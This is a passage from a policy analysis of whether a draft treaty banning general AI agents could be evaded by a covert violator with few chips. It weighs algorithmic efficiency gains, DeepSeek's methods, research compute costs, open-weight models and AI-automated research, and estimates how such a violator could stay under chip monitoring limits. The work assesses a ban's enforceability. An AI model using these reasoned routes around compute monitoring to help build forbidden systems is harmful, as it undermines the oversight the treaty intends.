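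At a loss of 5.3, which small models can reach, the advantage is a factor of 7.9, as in the ablations. At the harder target of 4.4, it is a factor of 29. Extending the curves to the training budgets of 2017 gives a factor of about 77. At 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, the study's figure for a typical notable model in 2023, even an early transformer would have an advantage of 352 times. The estimate of 7.2 that Scher and colleagues cite when they warn of sudden jumps may therefore be much too low for large runs.

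A second improvement, in how to divide a computing budget between a larger model and more training data, also depended on scale. Developers followed a 2020 recommendation that put too much into model size, until DeepMind researchers corrected it in 2022 with a model called Chinchilla. Gundlach and colleagues calculate that the correction reduced the computing needed by a factor of 3.7 at the 2023 budget.

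They estimate the total saving at that budget as

352 × 3.7 × 2.6 ≈ 3,360

where 2.6 covers everything else in the calculation. The total amounts to nearly twelve doublings of efficiency, of which the transformer and the Chinchilla correction supplied more than ten. This is what Gundlach and colleagues mean when they attribute 88 per cent of the gain to two scale-dependent changes. For small models they get a total of about 76, even after adding generous allowances for better data and for better ways of splitting text into units.

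Gundlach and colleagues found that the same two changes supplied most of the gain in every variation they tried, but their total of 3,360 is much less secure. They trained their models in three days on eight graphics processors, and none of the runs came near the budget of 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP. Even if the fits are right at the small end, the total could be anywhere from 485 to 35,860 if the difference between the two exponents is off by a quarter in either direction. They also gave a different total, 6,930, in their abstract for the 2026 ICML machine-learning conference.

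Because of this pattern, the measured rate of progress also depends on the baseline. Gundlach and colleagues imagine developers who train ever larger transformers with the same mixture-of-experts design, which uses only some of the model's parameters for each piece of text. The developers' efficiency seems to grow by 63 per cent a year when measured against LSTMs, because the transformer's lead widens as budgets grow, but it stays at twice that of an ordinary transformer.

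A developer whose computing budget rose fourfold every year, as budgets for notable models did, kept getting larger savings from the transformer without discovering anything new. A developer whose budget stayed the same, as a covert violator's would under monitoring, got the saving only once.

### How long a factor of 500 would take

In the worked example, a violator with sixteen H100s needed a 500-fold saving to train a forbidden agent within a year. The rates above imply how long the violator would have to wait for that saving, and two slower rates are also relevant.

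*Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms*, published by the research organisation Forethought in August 2026, uses an earlier version of the MIT results to calculate efficiency gains between 2017 and 2025. It puts the gain at 21,400 times for a developer whose computing budget grew with the frontier, and at 155 times for a budget fixed at 10^18 FLOP, a doubling every 13 months.

Even that rate depends almost entirely on the switch from LSTMs to transformers, which a violator today cannot make again. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, estimates the later savings in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026). He guesses that better learning algorithms have saved less than a factor of ten in computing since 2018, or about 30 per cent a year. He leaves data out of that figure, and stresses that he has never trained a large language model and wrote the post quickly.

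| Rate of saving | Where it comes from | Time to reach a factor of 500 |
|---|---|---|
| 60× a year | Scher's weighted mean for catch-up, 2023–2025 | 1.5 years |
| 16× a year | Scher's median for catch-up, 2023–2025 | 2.2 years |
| 6× a year | Rosetta Stone paper, leading models | 3.5 years |
| 3× a year | Ho and colleagues' 2024 study of pretraining, 2012–2023 | 5.7 years |
| Doubling every 13 months | Forethought, budget fixed at 10^18 FLOP | Nearly 10 years |
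| 30 per cent a year | Byrnes, learning algorithms since the transformer | About 24 years |

All these rates describe a period when thousands of researchers worked on the problem, many of them published their results, and compute for experiments grew quickly. A ban would change all of that, so the rates are not forecasts of progress under one. Gundlach and colleagues note that a method whose benefits depend on scale may look unremarkable in a small test, so a shortage of compute could also make discoveries harder.

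The 13-month rate needs particular care because 10^18 FLOP is a tiny training run by current standards. Sixteen H100s can do about 200,000 times as much in a year, which also exceeds the budget of 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP that the MIT study used for 2023. A violator's computing budget would therefore be small compared with those of the leading companies, but not compared with those used in the experiments. Like the budget in Forethought's example, it wouldn't grow.

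### A cap on training without a ban on research

Forethought concludes that if much of the saving came from growth in training runs, stopping that growth would slow the saving too. A cap on training would then hold better than the drafters of the treaty expected, and the draft's restrictions on research would be less necessary.

If efficiency doubled only every 13 months, the treaty's limit on unmonitored chips would take about seven years to shrink to the level of a home computer, compared with four years if efficiency tripled annually. At Scher's later estimate of twentyfold a year, it would take about eighteen months.

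Forethought also considers the opposite policy, in which governments let training runs grow but try to hold back research, and expects it to fail. If nobody had invented the transformer by 2026, even a very poor version of it would be an enormous improvement over an LSTM at current budgets. Larger runs make such improvements easier to notice, and may make possible others that do not work at all in smaller runs. Under the draft treaty, nobody could legally train a model above 10^24 FLOP, so such methods might stay undiscovered.

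This is a good reason to doubt the threefold figure as an argument for Article VIII. The policy conclusion also requires future improvements to depend on scale as the transformer did, and the evidence for that is mixed even within pretraining. Gundlach and colleagues found no sign that gains from the post-2017 components or the choice of optimizer depended on scale. They credit mixtures of experts with a constant factor of two, but Forethought cites two other studies in which the gain grows with compute. One estimates a sevenfold gain at 10^22 FLOP, the other a twentyfold gain at 10^20. If those studies are right, scale matters even more than Gundlach and colleagues suggest.

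### Better data and later training

A larger gap in the evidence concerns training data. The MIT experiments did not test it, and Gundlach and colleagues leave it out of their total of 3,360. Anson Ho, in his post for Epoch AI, thinks that data may account for most of the progress. He points out that GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 appeared almost six years apart. If efficiency improved tenfold a year, DeepSeek-V3 should be about a million times more efficient, yet the two designs do not look different enough to explain that. He also notes that capabilities improved in the year before his post without much growth in training compute, which is hard to explain by scale dependence alone.

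As a rough check, Byrnes compares the cost of training two models. OpenAI spent about $43,000 to train GPT-2 in 2019. A recent open project called nanochat matches it on a set of reasoning and knowledge tasks for $73, about 600 times less. Byrnes suggests that cheaper hardware might explain a factor of 6, better learning algorithms 5, engineering for particular chips 2.5, and better data 8, but these are guesses he chose to fit the total. Whatever the exact breakdown, nanochat is a small model, so its developers found large savings without a large training run.

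If data is the main source of progress, a fixed budget would protect a ban less well than Forethought suggests, but published theory would also be less useful to a violator. Good training data includes carefully filtered text and problems that companies pay experts to write, and Anson Ho reports that OpenAI and Anthropic spend billions of dollars on data-related costs. A violator could learn from a paper that such data helps, but would still have to obtain it. Some of the most valuable progress of the past few years may therefore consist of things that a violator would need to buy, steal or generate, and that a theorist could do little to supply.

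Post-training, the further training that turns a text predictor into a useful system, is even harder to assess because developers publish little about the compute it takes. Gundlach and colleagues cite one estimate that moving to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, was equivalent to using ten times more pretraining compute. These models need more compute to run, which offsets part of the saving in training, and a violator with sixteen chips would have to supply that compute too.

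Forethought suspects that this kind of post-training depends on scale. Reinforcement learning strengthens behaviour that succeeds, so it does little for a model that almost never succeeds, and several studies have found that small models stop improving early. But Forethought admits there is no conclusive evidence, and says its policy conclusions are less likely to hold if this suspicion is wrong.

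### The next transformer

The record of language models is also weak evidence about a different kind of AI. Forethought accepts that if each range of compute has its own useful algorithms, the past is a poor guide to what people might find next. Byrnes goes further and expects a successor to language models that would not get its abilities from training data and would need very little compute if implemented efficiently. A violator might then not need the 500-fold saving, because E*, the effective compute it has to reach, would be far lower.

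His reading of the record still helps us judge how such a change would unfold. He thinks that once people have a workable approach, they quickly get close to the best efficiency it allows, and he sees language models as weak support for this view. If he is right, most of a violator's advantage would come from finding the new approach, and comparatively little from refining it for years afterwards. But language models are evidence only about what happens after a breakthrough. The record contains no example of a system that learned without large amounts of data and matched language models at a fraction of their compute.

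Of the advances on record, the transformer comes closest to the kind of insight that worries the drafters. This single idea, published in 2017, accounted for 72 per cent of the gain that Gundlach and colleagues measured, again counting in doublings. At the 2023 budget it cut computing requirements by a factor of 352, close to the factor of 500 that the violator in the example needs. A ban that held up well against ordinary progress could still fail if someone found another idea that saved as much computing.

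A violator already has the transformer, though, and would need the factor of 500 on top of today's methods. In the MIT calculation, all the changes since the transformer, including the Chinchilla correction and mixtures of experts, together save a factor of about ten at the 2023 budget. These changes concern how networks are structured and trained, not how an agent plans, improves itself or keeps its goals.

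## DeepSeek and the cost of making discoveries with few chips

A covert violator that needs better methods has to discover them or take them from someone else. The record since 2012 shows how much computing good methods have saved, but not how much was used to find them. If discoveries take few chips, a violator can make its own in secret, and it matters less what other people publish. If they take thousands, a violator has too few chips to discover the methods that would make up for its shortage.

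The closest real case is DeepSeek, a Chinese company that has built models near the frontier while US export controls limited the chips it could buy. The match is loose because DeepSeek's work was legal, the company published much of it, and it had thousands of chips rather than sixteen. But it had good reason to get more out of each chip, and its papers describe how it tried.

### How DeepSeek saved computing

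DeepSeek trained V3, a model it released in December 2024, on 2,048 of Nvidia's H800 chips. Nvidia had designed the H800 for China, with slower connections between chips than the H100 has, to comply with the first US export controls. In October 2023 the US government stopped sales of the H800 to China too.

The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) describes a model with 671 billion parameters that uses only 37 billion of them for each token (a word or part of a word). The model is a mixture of experts. Most of its layers contain many small networks, called experts, and a router picks a few of them for each token. Because the other experts stay idle, DeepSeek could make the model much larger without adding much computing per token.

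Routers tend to send too much work to a few experts, so the chips that hold the other experts sit idle. Developers usually add a penalty during training to spread the work, but a strong penalty makes the model worse. DeepSeek instead relied mainly on an adjustable number added to each expert's score, which it lowered when the expert had too much work and raised when the expert had too little.

DeepSeek also compressed the model's attention, the mechanism by which a transformer uses information from earlier tokens. A transformer normally stores a detailed record of every token it has processed, and in long texts these records fill the chips' memory. V3 instead stores a short summary of each token and reconstructs the details when needed. This helps mostly in running the model and less in training it.

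The third big saving came from low-precision training, in which chips do much of the arithmetic with 8-bit numbers. Shorter numbers use less memory and let a chip do more operations per second, but the rounding errors can ruin a training run. DeepSeek reports being the first to show that the method works for an extremely large model. Its engineers also had the chips keep calculating while they exchanged data, so the slow connections delayed training less.

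Sanderson, Foley and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking LLM Advancement*, compare DeepSeek's V3 with Llama 3.1 405B, a Meta model with similar or slightly worse scores. Meta used about 11 times as many chip-hours as DeepSeek (30.84 million versus 2.788 million), even though Meta's chips were better. The researchers warn that other differences between the models affect this comparison.

A shortage of chips may well have pushed DeepSeek towards better methods, but it found most of them in other people's published work. Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, catalogued 17 innovations behind V3. DeepSeek had developed five of them, and other companies and universities had developed and published the other twelve. Even five may exaggerate DeepSeek's share, because developers tend to cite their own work.

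### What the $5.6 million left out

The V3 report gives a training cost of $5.576 million, which is 2.788 million chip-hours at an assumed rental price of $2 each. DeepSeek says this covers only the official training run, not earlier research and experiments "on architectures, algorithms, or data".

The reported hours are plausible. The rough formula used earlier, six times the 37 billion active parameters times the 14.8 trillion training tokens, gives 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP. Over the reported hours, each H800 would have done about 3.4 × 10^14 useful operations per second, close to the 4 × 10^14 that the worked example assumes for an H100. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) applies standard scaling formulas to V3, predicts about 2.5 million hours, and concludes that DeepSeek followed the usual scaling laws.

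For a covert violator, the research that DeepSeek left out of its figure matters most. Barnett's catalogue gives a minimum for some of it, since the published experiments behind DeepSeek's own five innovations total about 5.4 × 10^23 FLOP, a sixth of V3's training run. Sixteen H100s would need 2.7 years to repeat them, not counting any experiments that failed. A violator who read DeepSeek's papers could skip those years but would still need about 16 years to do the training run on the same chips.

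### More efficient and still short of chips

The methods in *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) save the most computing and memory on long texts. One type of layer in V4 merges the records of several tokens into one entry, then uses only the most relevant entries. Another type merges many more tokens at a time and uses every entry. With a million tokens of text, the larger model, V4-Pro, needs 27 per cent of the computing per token that V3.2 needed and a tenth of the memory for its records. DeepSeek presents this as a way to make long tasks more practical, so the saving is relevant to general agents.

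But DeepSeek used more computing even as its methods improved. V4-Pro activates 49 billion parameters per token, and DeepSeek trained it on 33 trillion tokens. By the same rough formula, that took about 9.7 × 10^24 FLOP, three times as much as V3. DeepSeek could have built only the smaller V4-Flash, which took about 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP, less than V3. In DeepSeek's own tests, the base version of V4-Flash beat that of V3.2 on most benchmarks.

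DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, has long described chips as the company's main constraint. In a 2024 interview quoted by Sanderson and colleagues, he said that money had never been the problem and that "bans on shipments of advanced chips are the problem". He apparently made the same point in more detail in a private meeting with investors, a transcript of which appeared online in July 2026.

The transcript warrants some caution because DeepSeek has not confirmed it, as Okdiario's *DeepSeek pone cifras a la brecha tecnológica con EEUU* notes, and Bloomberg had not verified it either, according to its report carried by Fortune (2026). But people familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that DeepSeek had paused a new round of fundraising partly because reports of Liang's comments had frustrated him, which would be odd if he had never made them. The Chinese business outlet Yicai also saw minutes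 of an investor meeting, and Zhang's *DeepSeek Founder Says China's Biggest AI Gap With US Is Computing Resources* quotes Liang from those minutes as saying that the biggest gap with the United States "lies in resources".

According to the minutes, as reported in Swissinfo's *Fundador de DeepSeek señala al acceso a computación como la mayor brecha*, DeepSeek is 12 to 18 months behind the leading American companies. By the same account, it gets comparable results with about a twentieth of the computing power and has roughly 20,000 of Nvidia's H-series chips or their equivalent. In the V4 report, DeepSeek estimated a gap of only three to six months, but it based that on reasoning benchmarks.

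Liang also told investors that he estimated a much larger model would need 50,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips or 200,000 of Huawei's 950 series, not counting any for research, according to GameStar's *»Nvidia schaufelt sich sein eigenes Grab«*. Huawei had allotted DeepSeek about 16,000, or 8 per cent of the Huawei chips it would need. Liang had a reason to stress the shortage, because he was speaking to people whose money could buy chips, but his company's behaviour fits what he said. In the transcript, he says that DeepSeek buys every chip it can find at a reasonable price. The Information's *DeepSeek Bets Big on Huawei Chips to Bypass U.S. Export Controls* reports that he also told investors that training on more Chinese chips was a priority, and that he expected Huawei to start delivering training chips as early as the fourth quarter of 2026. DeepSeek responded to scarcity by looking for both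 better methods and more chips.

### Borrowed answers and restricted chips

One complication is the suspicion that Chinese companies have trained their models on the answers of American models without permission, a form of distillation. Swissinfo reports that US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent warned of sanctions if Washington concluded that this had happened, and that Anthropic has accused Chinese rivals of trying to copy its systems' capabilities. As reported, both the warning and the accusation concern Chinese companies in general. DeepSeek's V3 report does describe distillation, but from R1, the company's own reasoning model.

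If DeepSeek did learn from rivals' models, some of its apparent efficiency came from computing that other companies paid for. Someone violating a ban could not count on having such models to learn from.

The other suspicion is about chips. Sanderson and colleagues mention doubts about DeepSeek's training figures. DeepSeek says it trained V3 on 2,048 H800s. The check against scaling formulas supports the number of hours, but it cannot show what other chips the company owned or used for research. The figure of 20,000 in the minutes cannot show this either, because the H series includes the H800 and chips such as the H100 and H200, which US export controls also cover. The figure counts equivalents, so it does not show how many restricted chips DeepSeek had or how it got them.

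Even by its own figures, DeepSeek had more than a thousand times as many chips as a violator with sixteen, so it is a poor model of one. Its record shows that a company with a twentieth of its rivals' computing power can stay fairly close behind them with the help of their published work.

### What 36 innovations cost to find

Barnett tried to measure directly how much computing discoveries require. He catalogued 36 innovations in pretraining that the developers of Llama 3 or DeepSeek-V3 used, including those they inherited from earlier versions. For each, he added up the computing used to train all the models in the original paper. He also recorded the speed of the hardware, when reported.

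Nine of the 36 took a negligible number of operations. Most of these do the same mathematics more efficiently, so the researchers did not need to train a whole model to see whether its answers got worse. But they often needed many chips, because many such methods spread training across them.

The other innovations ranged widely. The last column below uses the earlier assumption that sixteen H100s are busy 40 per cent of the time.

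| Innovation | Year | Computing in the published experiments | Time on sixteen H100s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 2017 | 4 × 10^19 FLOP | Under 2 hours |
| FlashAttention, a faster way to compute attention | 2022 | 6 × 10^20 FLOP | 27 hours |
| Chinchilla scaling laws | 2022 | 1.05 × 10^23 FLOP | 6 months |
| DeepSeek's compressed attention | 2024 | 1.6 × 10^23 FLOP | 9 months |
| Multi-token prediction, training a model to predict several tokens at once | 2024 | 3.9 × 10^23 FLOP | Nearly 2 years |

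Barnett asked how many of the innovations would still have been possible under a cap on computing. About half would have been possible with no more than the training compute of GPT-2, and about half with no more than eight H100s, which is half of what the draft treaty would leave unmonitored. He concludes that caps alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically, and that US export controls probably do not slow it much in rival states.

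For a violator, his catalogue looks even more encouraging at first. Multi-token prediction is the only one of the 36 innovations whose published experiments took more computing than sixteen H100s can do in a year. Many of the innovations that needed a lot of hardware concern training across hundreds or thousands of chips, and a violator with sixteen would have no use for them. For 24 of the 36, the experiments together used less than 10^22 FLOP, so no single run would have needed a report under the draft treaty.

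The trend is less encouraging for groups with few chips. Excluding innovations that took a negligible amount of computing, the computing used per innovation grew 2.5-fold a year (95 per cent confidence interval 1.9 to 3.4). Seven of the eight innovations from 2024 took more than 6 × 10^22 FLOP, or about four months on sixteen H100s. If the trend continued, the median would reach 10^24 FLOP by 2028, which would take the same chips five years. Part of the growth may reflect how much computing researchers had available, since people with large clusters tend to use them.

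The biggest gap in the data is failed experiments. Barnett counted only what appeared in the final papers, and he calls his totals a lower bound on the computing researchers used. If a violator had to try ten ideas to find one that worked, and each took the typical amount of computing for 2024, it would need about six years. The one-in-ten success rate is only an illustration, because nobody has measured the real one. Barnett suggests interviewing researchers to find out.

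Barnett also stresses that his totals are not the minimum computing each discovery required. Researchers with plenty of chips have little reason to use them sparingly, and under a cap they could run smaller experiments and stop unpromising ones sooner. They might also look for innovations that take less computing to find and are more useful to people with small systems. Barnett sums this up as "scarcity breeds creativity". This is the first half of the argument about violators, but his data cannot test it because they come from a period of relative abundance.

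### What small experiments can find

Small experiments are useful only if they identify the right ideas. Sanderson and colleagues separate compute-dependent innovations (their term for scale-dependent improvements) from compute-independent ones. From published results, they estimate a compute-equivalent gain of 20 to 50 for the transformer and 7 to 11 for mixtures of experts, and class both as compute-dependent. The gains from their compute-independent examples are smaller, at about 1.7 each for layer normalization and rotary embeddings (which encode word order).

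They then tested several methods on two small versions of GPT-2, with about 50 million and 110 million parameters. A gain below 1 means the method wasted computing power.

| Method | Class | Gain, smaller model | Gain, larger model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer normalization | Independent | 1.84 | 1.42 |
| Rotary embeddings | Independent | 1.87 | 1.35 |
| Both, plus FlashAttention | Independent | 3.48 | 1.80 |
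| Multi-query attention | Dependent | 0.67 | 0.93 |
| Sparse attention | Dependent | 0.52 | 0.96 |

Multi-query and sparse attention both reduce the work of looking back at earlier tokens, and many later systems use them or their descendants. A researcher who had only the smaller model would have rejected both methods.

The results fit the compute-independent class less neatly, because the combined gain of the three methods fell by almost half when the model roughly doubled in size. The compute-dependent methods improved but never beat the baseline. The experiments show that the ranking of methods can change with scale, but they covered only two model sizes, both quite small, so they don't show where the ranking settles.

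Sanderson and colleagues conclude that hardware controls would slow progress without stopping it. They add that a violator with few chips would still be at a disadvantage, because even when an idea needs only a small experiment, a laboratory with more chips can test many more ideas. They quote Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, describing how the company tries many ideas at small scale, takes the promising ones to medium scale, and puts the survivors into larger experiments. Such a violator could run the small experiments but not the final, larger ones.

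### Can more researchers replace experiments?

Economists have a standard way to describe this problem. Let K be the computing available for research and L the amount of human work. Together they produce research effort,

F = (γK^ρ + (1 − γ)L^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

Here γ sets the relative weight of computing, and σ, the elasticity of substitution, measures how easily one input can replace the other. When σ is above 1, the two are substitutes, so extra researchers can largely make up for missing chips. When it is below 1, they are complements, and a shortage of either holds back the whole project.

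Suppose a laboratory with 16,000 chips has to continue with 16. The table shows the effect of this cut for three values of σ, with the inputs weighted equally at the start.

| σ | Research effort that remains | Researchers needed to make up the loss |
|---|---|---|
| 2.58 | 33% | 3 times as many |
| 1 | 3% | 1,000 times as many |
| 0 | 0.1% | No number would be enough |

The top and bottom rows are close to the two estimates that Whitfill and Wu (2025) got from the same data in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* They studied whether AI systems that do AI research could speed up progress without more chips, which depends on the same elasticity. They collected 27 company-years of figures for OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, and looked at how the companies reacted as computing became cheaper relative to wages.

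The companies bought much more computing per employee. In the first version of the model, this gives σ = 2.58, which makes computing and researchers strong substitutes. But AI models grew over the same years, and so did the experiments needed to test a method near the frontier. The second version therefore counts how many near-frontier experiments a company could afford. These became more expensive even relative to wages, yet the companies did not replace them with more staff, so the estimate drops to −0.10. The model does not allow negative values, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero, which would mean that computing and researchers are perfect complements.

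Neither estimate is solid. Whitfill and Wu had no direct data on research computing, so they assumed, based on a press report about OpenAI in 2024, that every company in every year used a third as much computing for research as for training. That assumption holds the number of frontier experiments constant, and they acknowledge that the second estimate could be badly wrong as a result. The first estimate fell to 0.89 when they calculated the price of computing differently, which changes the result from substitutes to complements. They describe the results of their robustness checks as qualitatively similar, but this difference is large for a violator.

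Other economists have mostly had to assume an answer. *Economic impacts of AI-augmented R&D* (2022) starts from an elasticity of 1 between scientists and computing. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) treats the tasks that make up AI research as complements. It mentions computing for experiments as a possible bottleneck but does not model it separately.

Under the second version of Whitfill and Wu's model, a violator could also partly get around its shortage of chips. In that version, progress depends on the number of experiments relative to the size of the run that the company wants to improve. A violator with sixteen chips cannot train a frontier model, so it could size its experiments for its own small system. It would then need far less computing for research than the bottom row of the table suggests. It would probably miss methods that help only in large runs,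 but it could not have used those anyway.

### Why complements make published work more valuable

The elasticity concerns only finding an insight, not using it. The transformer clearly saves computing for anyone who uses it, whatever it took to find.

If researchers can substitute for experiments, a state running a secret project can hire more people to make up for running fewer experiments. It would lose some speed, but it could still work out much of what others decline to publish. Withholding a paper would then delay the project without stopping it, and publishing the paper would add little danger.

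If researchers and chips are complements, extra staff are of little use without more chips. Monitoring then raises the cost of discoveries as well as training, as in the extreme case of the simple cost model. A violator would have to take its insights from others, by reading their papers, stealing their secrets or starting from models they have already trained. Each published method would be worth more to the violator than to a company that can run its own tests. The claim that a ban makes publication more dangerous is strongest in this case.

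This argument is stronger for some publications than for others, though. The 2023 paper on 8-bit training that DeepSeek built on gives readers the results of experiments that would keep sixteen H100s busy for more than six months. A theorem about ideal agents usually comes with no experiments, so someone still has to turn it into a method and test whether the method works. If experiments are the bottleneck, that testing is the hardest part for a violator to do. So although a shortage of chips makes tested methods more valuable to a violator, it could make untested theory less useful.

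## Open-weight models as a cheaper route than new theory

A violator could skip most of this discovery and testing by starting from an open-weight model. The company that released it has already paid for the experiments and training, so the violator pays only to run it.

Running a model takes far less computing than training it. By the rough formula used for DeepSeek, training takes six operations per active parameter for each token, while running takes about two. DeepSeek trained V4-Pro on 33 trillion tokens, so the model would have to generate about 100 trillion to use as much computing as its training did. Barnett notes that a frontier model may need 10,000 or even 100,000 chips to train and only a few to run. Running costs are correspondingly small. Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that tests AI models, calculated in July that a typical task in its test suite cost 4 cents with V4-Pro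 and 94 cents with Kimi K3, a larger open-weight model.

Open-weight models are therefore the strongest objection to the claim that insight is a violator's cheapest route. Whether they are good enough depends on what the violator wants to build, and thus on what the ban is meant to prevent.

### The best open models in late 2026

At the start of December 2026, the leading open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights the Chinese company Moonshot AI had released on 4 November. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) compared models on an index designed to stay constant over time. Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 337, and Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, scored 323. The best closed model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368.

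Moonshot also published scores on tests of agent work, which the Chinese technology site IT之家 reported in *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜*. The table compares four of them with the scores of GLM-5.3, another Chinese open-weight model.

| Test | Kimi K3.1 Pro | GLM-5.3 | Best closed model listed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 (coding tasks on a command line) | 65.7 | 41.8 | 66.4 (Claude Opus 5.5) |
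| OSWorld V2.1 (operating a desktop computer) | 79.6 | not given | 81.8 (Claude Opus 5.5) |
| PostTrain Bench v1.2 (further training of other models) | 36.5 | 34.5 | 44.6 (Claude Fable 5.1) |
| Terminal-Bench-Science 0.1 (scientific work on a command line) | 38.1 | 8.1 | 68.1 (GPT-6 Astra) |

Kimi K3.1 Pro nearly matches the best closed models on ordinary agent work. But it trails them on the two tests closest to research, and by a wide margin on the scientific one.

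Moonshot has an obvious interest in these results, but there is also some independent evidence. Agent Arena ranks models using more than 17,500 real sessions in which people gave agents long tasks. The ranking is based on whether users confirmed that the work was done, how often they complained or corrected the agent, and how often the agent's commands failed. Kimi K3.1 Pro came first among open-weight models and thirteenth overall.

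### How far open models trail closed ones

Raschka measured each open-weight model's lag by finding when a publicly available closed model had first reached the same score. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind on the day its weights came out, and 93 days behind by 3 December. Ergo was 175 days behind at its release. There is no steady trend, since Llama 3.1 405B was only 71 days behind in 2024. Using a different index, Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that the lag had averaged four months since January. That gap was about as large as the one between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

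The lag is longer in some specialised fields. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a running list of its findings, puts it at six to seven months for hacking skills in October 2026 and about seven months for a test of visual reasoning about furniture assembly. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) found in July that the best open-weight model for hacking was four months behind on narrow tasks and seven months behind on longer ones. *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026) reports that Kimi K3 scored 32.2 per cent in a joint British and American test that month, against an average of 76.2 per cent for leading US models.

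Public tests may also overstate how well open models perform. *How far behind are open models*, a post on the forum LessWrong, compares results on public and private tests and concludes that the public ones underestimate the gap by almost a factor of two. Part of that difference may be an artefact, because private testers often rely on outside companies to host open models, and some hosts may run them badly. Raschka's figures could also be too low because companies may reach a score privately long before they release anything. A lag of six months or more on difficult work seems plausible.

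The lag between open-weight and closed models would matter less under a ban than in a commercial race, because a violator would not keep falling behind if closed developers stopped too. It could use the open-weight models released before the ban, which might be several months behind the best system at the time. Governments could not recall those files. Kimi K3.1 Pro takes up about 5.6 terabytes at full precision, so it fits on one large hard drive, and Barnett points out that nobody knows how to verify that every copy of a model is gone.

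### Two bans, two kinds of violator

Suppose first that the ban covers any general agent, including those that already exist. Kimi K3.1 Pro fits the definition reasonably well, since people already give it many kinds of long tasks. A violator could break this ban just by running it. The violator would not need to train a model or save compute, and a theorem about ideal agents would add little.

The limit on unmonitored chips would hinder violators only slightly. Even compressed, Kimi K3.1 Pro takes up about 1.4 terabytes, slightly more than the combined memory of sixteen H100s, but many useful models are much smaller. Epoch AI found in August 2025 that models small enough to run on consumer graphics cards matched the performance of frontier models within a year or less.

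Now suppose the ban aims only to stop systems more capable than today's. Existing models then set a ceiling, and a violator has to find a way past it. In the worked example, the forbidden agent took 10^26 FLOP to train, and sixteen chips needed a 500-fold improvement in methods to supply that in a year. V4-Pro took about 9.7 × 10^24 FLOP. Even if every one of those operations counted towards the new agent, which is generous, the violator would still need

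(10^26 − 9.7 × 10^24) / (2 × 10^23) ≈ 450

as its improvement factor. An open-weight model would give the violator everything it needs to break the first ban, but would barely reduce the insight it needs to break the second.

This calculation treats all training alike, but further training can sometimes improve an old model a lot. Kimi K3.1 Pro is an example. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes it as Kimi K3 with "substantially larger post-training compute" and reports that its score on the company's test of long coding tasks rose from about 56 to 61 per cent. The draft treaty limits further training to keep such gains small, but a method that achieved more with each operation would weaken the limit. Insight about post-training might therefore be more valuable to a violator than insight about training from scratch.

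The published proposals mostly adopt the second reading. Scher and colleagues would let people keep running existing models, and Barnett assumes the same rule because he judges these models not to be catastrophically dangerous. He also sees a political advantage, since people would lose less under a ban if they could keep the systems they already use. Aguirre's controls apply mainly when someone trains or releases a system. Bengio and colleagues propose an alternative to building agents but no rule for agents that people have already downloaded.

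Under the bans that people have actually proposed, theoretical insight remains useful to violators even when open-weight models are available. Under a ban on all general agents, open-weight models would make insight nearly redundant, so published weights would be a much greater concern than published theory.

### When the models do research

A capability ceiling works only if the models under it cannot help people build models above it. Barnett warns that models able to automate AI research "could drive rapid algorithmic progress through inference alone", meaning just by being run. He therefore counts such a model as catastrophically dangerous even if it could do no direct harm. The case for letting people run existing models depends on those models being too weak at research to do this, and by late 2026 that was no longer obvious.

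The most striking claims come from the companies themselves. In *Research acceleration*, OpenAI (2026) announced in September that it had built an "automated research intern", meaning a system that can work under human direction on well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Help Net Security reported that more than half of the successful agent tasks lasting four to eight hours still needed human intervention. In the same month, Anthropic said that its Claude models had led 26 per cent of its AI research and development in August, up from less than 1 per cent in February. People supervised that work, and Anthropic's own models produced the ratings. Both companies were assessing their own work, and both benefit from a reputation for rapid progress.

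An outside test had less favorable results. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) had agents running Claude Opus 4.8 work on research questions from unpublished work for NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. The agents did all the engineering, but the original researchers rejected both results. A further run on one of the questions with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had a similar outcome. Two case studies are limited evidence, and newer models have appeared since. Still, the results are compatible with OpenAI's claims, because an agent that can carry out a well-defined task may still be unable to produce a convincing paper from an open question.

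In October 2026, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts written by an unreleased model in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. Many came with proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step, but OpenAI warned that the results without such proofs could contain errors. Pure mathematics is theoretical work that needs no training experiments, so a shortage of chips to run them would not hold it back.

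A covert violator could not download that model, or the ones that OpenAI and Anthropic use internally. The evidence for open-weight models is thinner. Moonshot describes a test in which Kimi K3.1 Pro built a simulator of human walking and improved the program that controlled the body. Over 167 rounds, the simulated person went from collapsing within seconds to walking for 11.2 seconds. When one way of improving the arm movements failed, the model investigated how the simulator behaved. This is recognisably experimental work, but it is a single success that the company chose to publicise. The wide gap on Terminal-Bench-Science better indicates what a violator would lack.

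If open-weight models did become good researchers, inspectors would have to detect forbidden uses of them or check that chips ran only approved models. Barnett thinks inspectors would also have to cover clusters small enough to escape the original limits, which might be too difficult.

### What a violator would gain

A capable model could do roughly the work of a team of junior researchers. It could read the literature, suggest changes, write code to test them and interpret the results. The violator would then need to recruit fewer specialists, which would make the project harder to notice.

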